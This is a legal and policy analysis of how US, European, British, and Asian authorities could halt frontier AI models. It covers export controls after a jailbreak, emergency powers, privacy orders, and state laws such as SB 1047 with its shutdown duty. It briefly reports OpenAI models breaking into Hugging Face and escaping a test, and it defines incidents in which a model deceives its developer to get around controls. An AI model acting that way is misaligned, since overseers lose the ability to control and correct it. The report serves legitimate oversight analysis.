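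Harvard Law Review answered by comparing a conversation with a model to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the chance of laborious copying does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why it should make a conversation with a model one. The comparison is good but incomplete, because the exclusion covers only people inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export.

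The department had a sound argument that the existing rules covered model weights and an arguable one that they covered some of the models' answers. Its argument that they covered access alone was weak, but it needed that argument to cut off foreign customers.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill to fill this gap. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, as passed by the House, would let the Commerce Secretary regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Congressional committees would have to be told about planned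 rules in advance but could not veto them.

By June the bill was before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the department currently lacks the power, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. The inference is fair, though legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. The Senate version's sponsors said only that current law does not "explicitly" address remote access, according to the Office of Sen. McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

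The bill would settle most of the argument about access, but it would still restrict people by nationality and would not require the department to show a developer the evidence against its model.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawsuits and has employees in Canada, had been using Fable 5 to build and run its platform. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction to block its enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported.

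Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The second law bars the government from using its emergency powers to restrict "informational materials" such as publications, and Legion said this exemption also protected Fable 5. Section 4817 gives that argument some support because it forbids the Secretary from applying the section's controls to anything the exemption covers. A court would still have had to decide whether an AI model resembles a publication.

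Legion dropped its case, *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, after the government lifted the restrictions. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of its lawyers, who said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered that question, so the department can send another letter on the same legal theory.

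### Speed, fairness and the cost to defenders

Both models were offline by midnight on the day of the letter, whereas the ordinary EU route to withdrawal might take 12 weeks. If criminals had been using the jailbreak to attack hospitals that Friday, the American method would have been far better for the hospitals. The order also gave Anthropic a strong reason to act, and within 18 days the company had blocked the reported technique and promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks in future.

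Much of that speed came from skipping steps that might have exposed a mistake. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The department could have made the order fairer without much delay, for example by attaching the technical report to the letter and having the restrictions expire after ten days unless it renewed them with written reasons. Instead, the restrictions applied "until further notice", and the four House members had to ask what Anthropic could do to have them lifted.

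A company has few ways to challenge such an order. The U.S. Code exempts export-control decisions from the general statute that lets courts review whether agencies acted reasonably. A company can still argue that the department that issued the order exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials misread the evidence. Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate with the department. The company was also preparing to go public, which gave it another reason to settle quickly.

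The government treated similar models differently. GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5 on the reported tasks but stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein cited reports that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models. The order also came while the Pentagon was trying to blacklist Anthropic, an effort a judge struck down in August, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, which made it easier to suspect retaliation.

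The administration's more innocent explanation is that Anthropic would not cooperate. OpenAI did cooperate two weeks later, when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6, and received no such letter. But section 744.22 concerns the risk that a foreign military intelligence service will obtain the item, and a company's cooperation is relevant only if it affects that risk. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau could instead publish a temporary control based on technical thresholds. Every developer could then see which models the control covered, and officials would find it harder to single out a company they disliked.

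The shutdown also deprived defenders of a tool. According to Just Security, several allied governments had been relying on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems and lost it overnight. The approved American organisations had to wait two weeks for access, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its wider group of domestic and foreign partners. It is hard to know how many flaws went unrepaired in the meantime, or whether the shutdown prevented any attacks. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, concluded that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

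The department has kept the option open. In July Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. To challenge that claim safely in court, a developer would have to cut off its foreign users first and then wait for a ruling, possibly until the model was no longer worth selling.

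## Other existing laws that could be used to stop a model

If a court rejected the legal theory behind the June export-control order, officials would have to use another law. Several other powers in American and British statutes might apply to a dangerous model, and Italy's privacy regulator has already used one of its powers to take a chatbot offline.

### What American officials could try

| Law | Who acts | What they must find | Fastest first step | What it reaches |
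|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | The president, usually through the Commerce Department | They need the information to carry out the Act | Subpoena within a day | Information |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | The president or a federal agency | The order promotes national defence | Days | Contracts and supplies |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president | A national emergency that comes largely from abroad | On signature | Dealings with foreigners |
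| Communications Act, section 606(c) | The president | War or a national emergency | On signature | Operation of some electronic equipment |
| Foreign technology supply-chain rules | Commerce Department | A supplier tied to a hostile country poses an undue risk | Months | Sale and use of foreign technology |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The commission, then a federal judge | A probable unfair or deceptive practice | Days | Information and sale |

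### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. The act originally let the government requisition property, but that power expired in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

Its strongest tool for learning about a model is section 705, which lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and property, and take sworn testimony, according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. The maximum penalty for wilful refusal is a $10,000 fine, a year in jail or both, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4555*. The fine is too small to matter much to a frontier developer, though its executives might worry about jail.

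President Biden relied on the Act in October 2023, when the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful models. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections for the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some of those tests checked whether the model could find software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. A model could meet the order's definition of dangerous even if it had safeguards, so a company could not avoid the rule by adding filters.

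The department began requiring reports by 29 January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. It later proposed a permanent regulation with quarterly reports but never completed it, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reporting requirement gave officials information but no power to delay a release, so a company could report an alarming test result and launch the model the next day.

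Critics said the Act was about production and could not support such a rule. The Institute for Law & AI found that argument weak but noted that agencies had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, so continuous reporting was unusual. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that no part of the Act clearly covers forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting. Section 705 is therefore a reasonable basis for demanding a company's records about a jailbreak, but it is doubtful whether the government could use it to test the model itself.

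Title I goes further, letting the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' and allocate materials, services and facilities. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought Hegseth probably had Title I in mind. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat within days and moved to blacklist the company instead.

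Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply more, with fewer restrictions. Using Title I to stop a model would serve nearly the opposite purpose. The Institute for Law & AI describes two indirect methods: giving scarce chips only to developers that meet safety conditions, or ordering a developer to put other work ahead of a dangerous model. It considers either use unlikely and unprecedented. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defence. That requirement is an obstacle to using Title I against a jailbroken model, where the problem is that too many people can get it.

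In practice the government often uses the Act to pay for production. In October 2026, for example, it put $42 million into a gas pipeline, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026).

Section 708 might be more useful in an emergency. It protects companies from antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. If one jailbreak worked on several companies' models, the developers could agree to withdraw them all at the same time. One of the main reasons a developer might refuse to act alone is that it could lose customers to a competitor that stayed online, and a joint withdrawal would prevent that.

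The Act may soon lapse. Most of it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* says the stopgap that became law in September funds the government until 11 December. If the Act's extension ends on the same date, Congress has only days to renew it. Section 705's text keeps that section in force for two years after the rest of the Act expires.

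### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the main law behind American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals. Biden's 2023 order used an existing emergency over foreign cyberattacks to direct the Commerce Department to propose reporting rules for cloud companies whose foreign customers trained large models. A later president might use the same emergency to stop a developer from serving foreigners. The developer might then have to shut the model down for everyone, as in June.

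The developer could then invoke IEEPA's exception for "informational materials", as Legion did over Fable 5, and a similar exception for personal communications. In September 2020 a federal judge in Washington relied on these exceptions to block a ban on new downloads of the video app TikTok, hours before it was due to begin. A chatbot's answers are mostly text, so a developer would have a good chance of winning a similar order.

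The government could reply that working attack code is a tool, even though it is written as text. That argument is decent for attack code and stronger for the weights, which people cannot read, but it is weak for the millions of harmless answers that a complete ban would also stop. Harvard Law Review judged IEEPA an even weaker basis for the June order than export law, partly because of the exception. The Supreme Court has struck down most of Trump's emergency tariffs, which were imposed under IEEPA, so judges will probably want clear authority for any new use of it.

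Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or seize certain electronic devices in an emergency, but it probably doesn't cover data centres. The relevant passage applies to devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. Computers emit some radiation, so a very literal reading might include a data centre, but a court would probably find that reading absurd. No president has ever used the section.

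### Foreign suppliers, consumer protection and injunctions

The supply-chain rules come from a 2019 executive order on technology from "foreign adversaries", which include China and Russia. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used the rules to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. Kaspersky had to stop new sales in July and updates in September. The rules could probably apply to a chatbot hosted by a Chinese company, but they do not cover an American model with a dangerous jailbreak.

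The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against domestic companies. It can order them to answer questions for an industry study without accusing them of anything, as it did with seven providers of companion chatbots in September 2025. It can also ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency ban, before proving its case.

To win one, the FTC would need evidence of an unfair or deceptive practice. A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the FTC can pursue companies that give others the means to deceive people, and that some FTC settlements have required companies to delete models they built with illegally collected data. But the institute reports doubts about using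 consumer law against threats such as weapons development.

Deception might be easier to prove if the company kept advertising its cyber filter as reliable after learning of the jailbreak. But a judge could remedy that by ordering the company to correct the advertisement, which would leave the model online. The FTC would have an even weaker case against a company that promptly told its customers about the flaw.

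Victims and state attorneys general can also ask a court for an injunction. A hospital under attack could easily show that it would suffer serious harm if the judge waited, but it would have more difficulty showing that the developer, as well as the attacker, had probably broken a legal duty to it.

### How Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets national authorities limit or ban a company's use of personal data. On 30 March 2023, Italy's authority, the Garante, used this power to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. The Garante said OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training. It also objected to ChatGPT's inaccurate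 answers about people and its lack of any age check.

A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day of the order, even though the order did not explicitly ban any model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, stayed available because the order applied only to OpenAI's service.

In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted. ChatGPT returned on the 28th, after OpenAI added clearer notices, an age check, and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company challenged the fine.

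On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what data they collected and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but people could still run DeepSeek's published weights on their own computers.

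Both orders show that a regulator can act within days if it has the power to limit processing before finishing its investigation. The outcome also depends heavily on how the company responds. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian customers and negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the regulator had any authority over it.

Italy would find it harder to repeat its order against OpenAI today. In 2023 the company had no EU base, so any national data protection authority could act. It has since made an Irish company responsible for European users' data, so Ireland's regulator now takes the lead. Italy could still act alone in exceptional circumstances, but only within Italy and for up to three months. The order would also have to concern data protection. A jailbreak that exposed users' conversations would probably qualify, but one that only helped criminals write attack code probably would not.

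### What British ministers could do

| Law | Who acts | What they must find | Fastest first step | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | A serious emergency is happening or about to happen, and existing laws may not be enough | Same day | Potentially information, sale and operation |
| National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A minister | An acquisition may threaten national security | Interim order within days | The deal and what the buyer acquires |
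| Online Safety Act 2023 | Ofcom, the communications regulator, with a court order for blocking | A service covered by the Act is breaking its duties | Days for an interim court order, usually much longer | Information and access from Britain |
| Data protection law | The data protection regulator | A breach of data protection law | 24 hours | Information and use of personal data |

Suppose the UK institute told ministers that a jailbreak in an American company's model could be used to shut down hospital computers, and that the company would not fix it. Ministers would presumably first call the company and the US government, while the NCSC warned hospitals. If that failed, the Civil Contingencies Act would be their strongest legal option.

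The Act lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of health services. The regulations can ban specified activities, so the government could use them to order the developer to stop offering or running the model in Britain. They must be proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days even with approval, although ministers can make new ones.

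Ministers would have to show that the emergency had begun or was about to begin. An institute report that the jailbreak worked in a laboratory might not be enough, but evidence that criminals were preparing to use it probably would be. No government has used these powers, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, and Britain would struggle to enforce them against a company with no staff or computers in the country. They would be easier to enforce against Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

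The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or place conditions on a deal in which someone gains control of a company or a sensitive asset, including software and know-how. In July 2022 the government used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. It could also stop a developer licensing its weights to a suspicious buyer. But the Act applies only to acquisitions, so the discovery of a jailbreak in an existing model would not trigger it, and it would be a stretch to treat every customer's subscription as an acquisition.

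Ofcom can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue under the Online Safety Act, and it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. The Act mainly covers search engines and services where users share content, so a chatbot without those features may fall outside it. In February 2026 ministers promised to extend its illegal-content duties to all chatbots. Those duties would still be poorly suited to a cyber jailbreak, because hacking is not on the Act's list of priority offences. Ministers can direct Ofcom to make a service publish a statement about how it is responding to a threat to public safety or national security, but they cannot use that power to shut the service down.

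Britain's data protection regulator can demand compliance within 24 hours in an urgent case. Like the Garante, though, it can act only on a breach of data protection law, and ministers cannot order it to act. It has also moved more slowly than the Garante on chatbots. In October 2023 it threatened to stop the social media company Snap from using people's data in its chatbot, My AI. It closed the case in May 2024 without a ban, after Snap improved its risk assessment.

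Ministers could also ask Parliament for a new law. Parliament can pass one in a day, as it did on Saturday 12 April 2025 with an Act that let the government direct the running of a steelworks threatened with closure. A similar Act for an AI model would be easier to defend in court than a strained reading of an old statute. It would need a majority willing to act at once, and it would help if officials had a draft ready.

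### Which laws could work within days

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act could plausibly halt a hosted model within days if an attack was close and the developer had enough of a presence in the country to fear the penalties. An order under privacy law could work as fast in Britain or Italy, but only if the danger involved personal data. Of the American laws, IEEPA is the most likely to get a model switched off quickly. A judge might well suspend an IEEPA order soon afterwards, but even a short shutdown could give the developer time to install a filter. An FTC restraining order is possible if the developer has misled its customers.

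Most of the other laws are weaker than they look. Title I of the Defense Production Act and section 606(c) of the Communications Act are broadly worded but fit a hosted model poorly. The investment and supply-chain rules apply only to certain kinds of deals or suppliers, and the Online Safety Act applies only to certain kinds of services.

American officials would find it hardest to stop a model if a US company had been honest about a jailbreak in it and American criminals were about to use that jailbreak against American hospitals. No federal law discussed here clearly lets officials halt the model in that case, but they could still help the hospitals. Ball and Frazier point to the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, which the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, can use to help organisations find and repair weaknesses when a significant incident is imminent.

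## Shutdown duties and enforcement in US state law

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have filled part of this gap in federal law. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed a way to switch it off, and the state's attorney general could have sued a company that released a dangerous one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that make frontier developers disclose more, but none of these laws includes the shutdown duty.

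### Which models SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. A company that further trained someone else's covered model would have taken on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have updated both thresholds for operations every year.

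The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A cyberattack counted if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. Harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have got the same information from a source other than a covered model. Anthropic might have used that exception to defend Fable 5, because weaker models had matched it on the reported tasks.

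### What a "full shutdown" meant

Before training began, the developer had to be able to stop the training, the model, and every derivative it controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with limited further training, and copies combined with other software. The duty therefore covered training and internal deployment, unlike an EU withdrawal request.

The bill did not require a developer to be able to shut down copies of a model outside its control, such as stolen copies or copies other people made from published weights. It did separately require protection against theft.

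The developer also had to write and follow a safety protocol, and to publish a redacted version. The protocol had to describe in detail when the developer would carry out a full shutdown, but the bill let the developer set those conditions. When carrying out a shutdown, it had to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

A separate clause barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything except training, testing and complying with the law. A developer that was able to shut down such a model would still have broken this rule by keeping it running for other purposes.

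Cloud companies had a parallel duty if they operated computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach the bill's training threshold in about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check who the customer was and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut off any resources the customer was using to train or run models. If a developer on rented computers refused to stop, the operator could have stopped it, but the bill did not say when the operator had to do so.

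### Who could have forced a shutdown

Only a court could have ordered a shutdown, and the attorney general would have had to sue and ask a judge for an injunction. The bill did not require proof of harm for an injunction, so the attorney general could have sought one as soon as a company broke any rule, for example by starting to train a model without an off switch. California judges can grant temporary orders within days, before a trial.

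Fines were harder to get because the violation had to have caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or to pose an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and any later violation up to 30%.

A developer that spent $100 million on computing power, roughly the minimum for a covered model, could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a second. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power, the limits would have been $100 million and $300 million. These limits did not depend on what the model earned, so a company with a cheaply trained but very profitable model might have easily afforded the fine. But the attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which the bill did not cap.

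An earlier version of the bill would have created a specialist regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to receive developers' compliance certificates and incident reports. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described proposals to place the division under a new Board of Frontier Models and let it update the definition of a covered model from 2027. The attorney general would still have enforced the bill.

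In August 2024, the legislature amended the bill twice (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*) and removed the division. The final version kept the nine-member board, but only to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance. Reports would have gone to the attorney general, whose office would have needed to find its own technical experts to judge them.

### Arguments about the off switch

The duty would have been fairly easy for the developer of a hosted model to meet. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June 2026 without any such law, though it only had to end customers' access. Stopping a training run, thousands of internal AI agents and every adapted version of a model at the same time is harder, and a company that has not planned for it may miss something in an emergency. An injunction is also of limited use if the company cannot carry it out quickly.

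Critics worried that the shutdown duty would hurt open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might later switch off. The final text largely addresses this concern, because the duty covered only copies the developer controlled. Open-weight developers had more reason to worry about other clauses, which required them to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks and made no exception for copies on other people's machines.

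A shutdown can also do damage, as allied governments found when they lost access to Mythos 5. The bill would have required developers to consider such effects, but a company afraid of being sued might still have switched off too much. A mechanism that can stop every copy at once is also an attractive target for a hacker or a disgruntled employee, so the company would have had to guard it well.

OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that after the amendments "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*.

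### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected mainly to choosing models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also thought it imposed strict standards on large models even for basic functions, regardless of whether they were used in a high-risk setting. He did not single out the shutdown duty for criticism. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks and warned against holding back innovation.

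The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, attributes the veto to fears about California's competitiveness in AI. Those fears were part of the reason, but Newsom devoted more of his veto message to the bill's design. His criticism of size thresholds was reasonable, yet a year later he signed a law that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold matters less in that law because the law requires much less of the companies above it.

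### What the three new laws kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework, according to the committee's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) followed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy many of SB 53's definitions almost word for word. All three apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

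| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing duty on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits on 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
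| Reports on internal use | Statement within 30 days of first use beyond training and testing | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months | Summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty per violation | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
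| Power to stop a model | Injunction from a court | None | None based on danger | None based on danger |

SB 53 dropped the requirements for an off switch and audits, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the duties on cloud companies. It kept the published safety plan, now called a frontier AI framework, which a large developer must follow. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions and then left it online, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

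New York's legislature originally passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act, which barred large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* replaced that version with one much closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

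MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original law would have given the attorney general access to each developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final version of the RAISE Act creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to receive reports and write rules. The office can consider adding reporting requirements, so the state could respond to a new kind of danger without waiting for its legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports under SB 53, has a narrower job.

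Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the state receives a redacted report and has no right to the full one. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general demand the full report.

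New York and Illinois both prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contact people, and neither law lets officials reject it because the model is dangerous. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company of this size.

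The larger penalties are also small. BillTrack50 lists California's maximum as $1 million, which a company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about every 13 minutes. The $3 million maximum in the other two states equals less than 40 minutes of revenue. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity or the use of a proven violation in a private lawsuit.

### When a jailbreak must be reported

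SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, which could include a critical failure of technical controls. A jailbreak that enabled serious cyberattacks would probably have counted even before anyone used it. The company would have had 72 hours to report the incident to the attorney general.

The new laws define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly. The term covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage, so a jailbreak that nobody has exploited does not qualify.

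Even a successful attack might not meet the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, which is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. For cyberattacks, the model must also have acted with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write attack code and then ran the code himself, the developer could argue that a human had been in charge. SB 1047 avoided this problem by also covering models that gave precise instructions for an attack.

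The new laws are stricter in that they exclude information only if it is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer could not use this exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gave the same answer.

The deadlines also start at different points. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company still investigating could argue that the 15 days have not begun. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This gives companies less room to delay but may produce more mistaken reports.

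Officials could learn about a dangerous model before its release from the quarterly summaries of internal risks, but usually not from incident reports. However, the company only has to summarise the assessments it has made, and none of the three laws lets officials check those assessments by testing the model.

### California's case against OpenAI

Only California's law was in force during 2026, and no penalty under it is publicly known. The state has not yet published figures on incidents, and its first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

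California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless acted against a frontier developer. In August he announced a formal investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

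California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). According to Scripps News, the case concerns public nuisance and deceptive safety claims (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

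A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a community. States have long brought such claims against polluters, and more recently against opioid companies. Their advantage over SB 53 is that a court that finds a nuisance can order the defendant to end it. Bonta might therefore win restrictions on how OpenAI tests its models, a remedy closer to SB 1047's injunctions than anything in SB 53. But he would have to persuade a judge that old law written for physical dangers applies to a model that escaped from a test.

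The lawsuit came about four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which is quick for litigation. That pace would still be far too slow if criminals were already using a jailbreak, unless the attorney general immediately asked for a temporary order.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Trump administration and many in the industry would prefer one national set of rules. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws but did not impose it, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

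In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. To displace the state laws, the administration needs a federal statute that overrides them or a court ruling that they are invalid, perhaps on free speech grounds.

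Congress had passed no such statute by early December 2026. H.R. 9363 would weaken state enforcement more narrowly, by limiting how regulators may use what companies tell the US center.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws essentially a national framework. For frontier developers, that description is more accurate than the emerging patchwork of state laws that Levi and colleagues see. The definitions are so similar that one safety framework should satisfy all three states, and a company can meet every incident deadline by following the shortest. Illinois's audits are the main extra burden.

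The states have also left room for federal rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, he stressed the "absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard only if the standard also requires independent audits, so a voluntary scheme without audits, such as the one in H.R. 9363, would not qualify. If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, California could probably continue its nuisance case, because nuisance law applies to every industry.

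## Enforcement powers in South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026 and lets a ministry order a company to stop violating it. SB 1047, a California bill that never became law, partly inspired the act's safety duties for very large models, according to Park (2026) in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. Japan's government can only advise companies and publicise what they do. China reviews public chatbots before launch and can suspend them afterwards.

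### South Korea's duties for the largest models

Article 32 of the Korean law covers AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 operations. Under a government decree, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose risks that could broadly and significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached the threshold, and probably only a few American ones had. Park thinks the threshold needs to be reconsidered, because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computing power it uses while answering.

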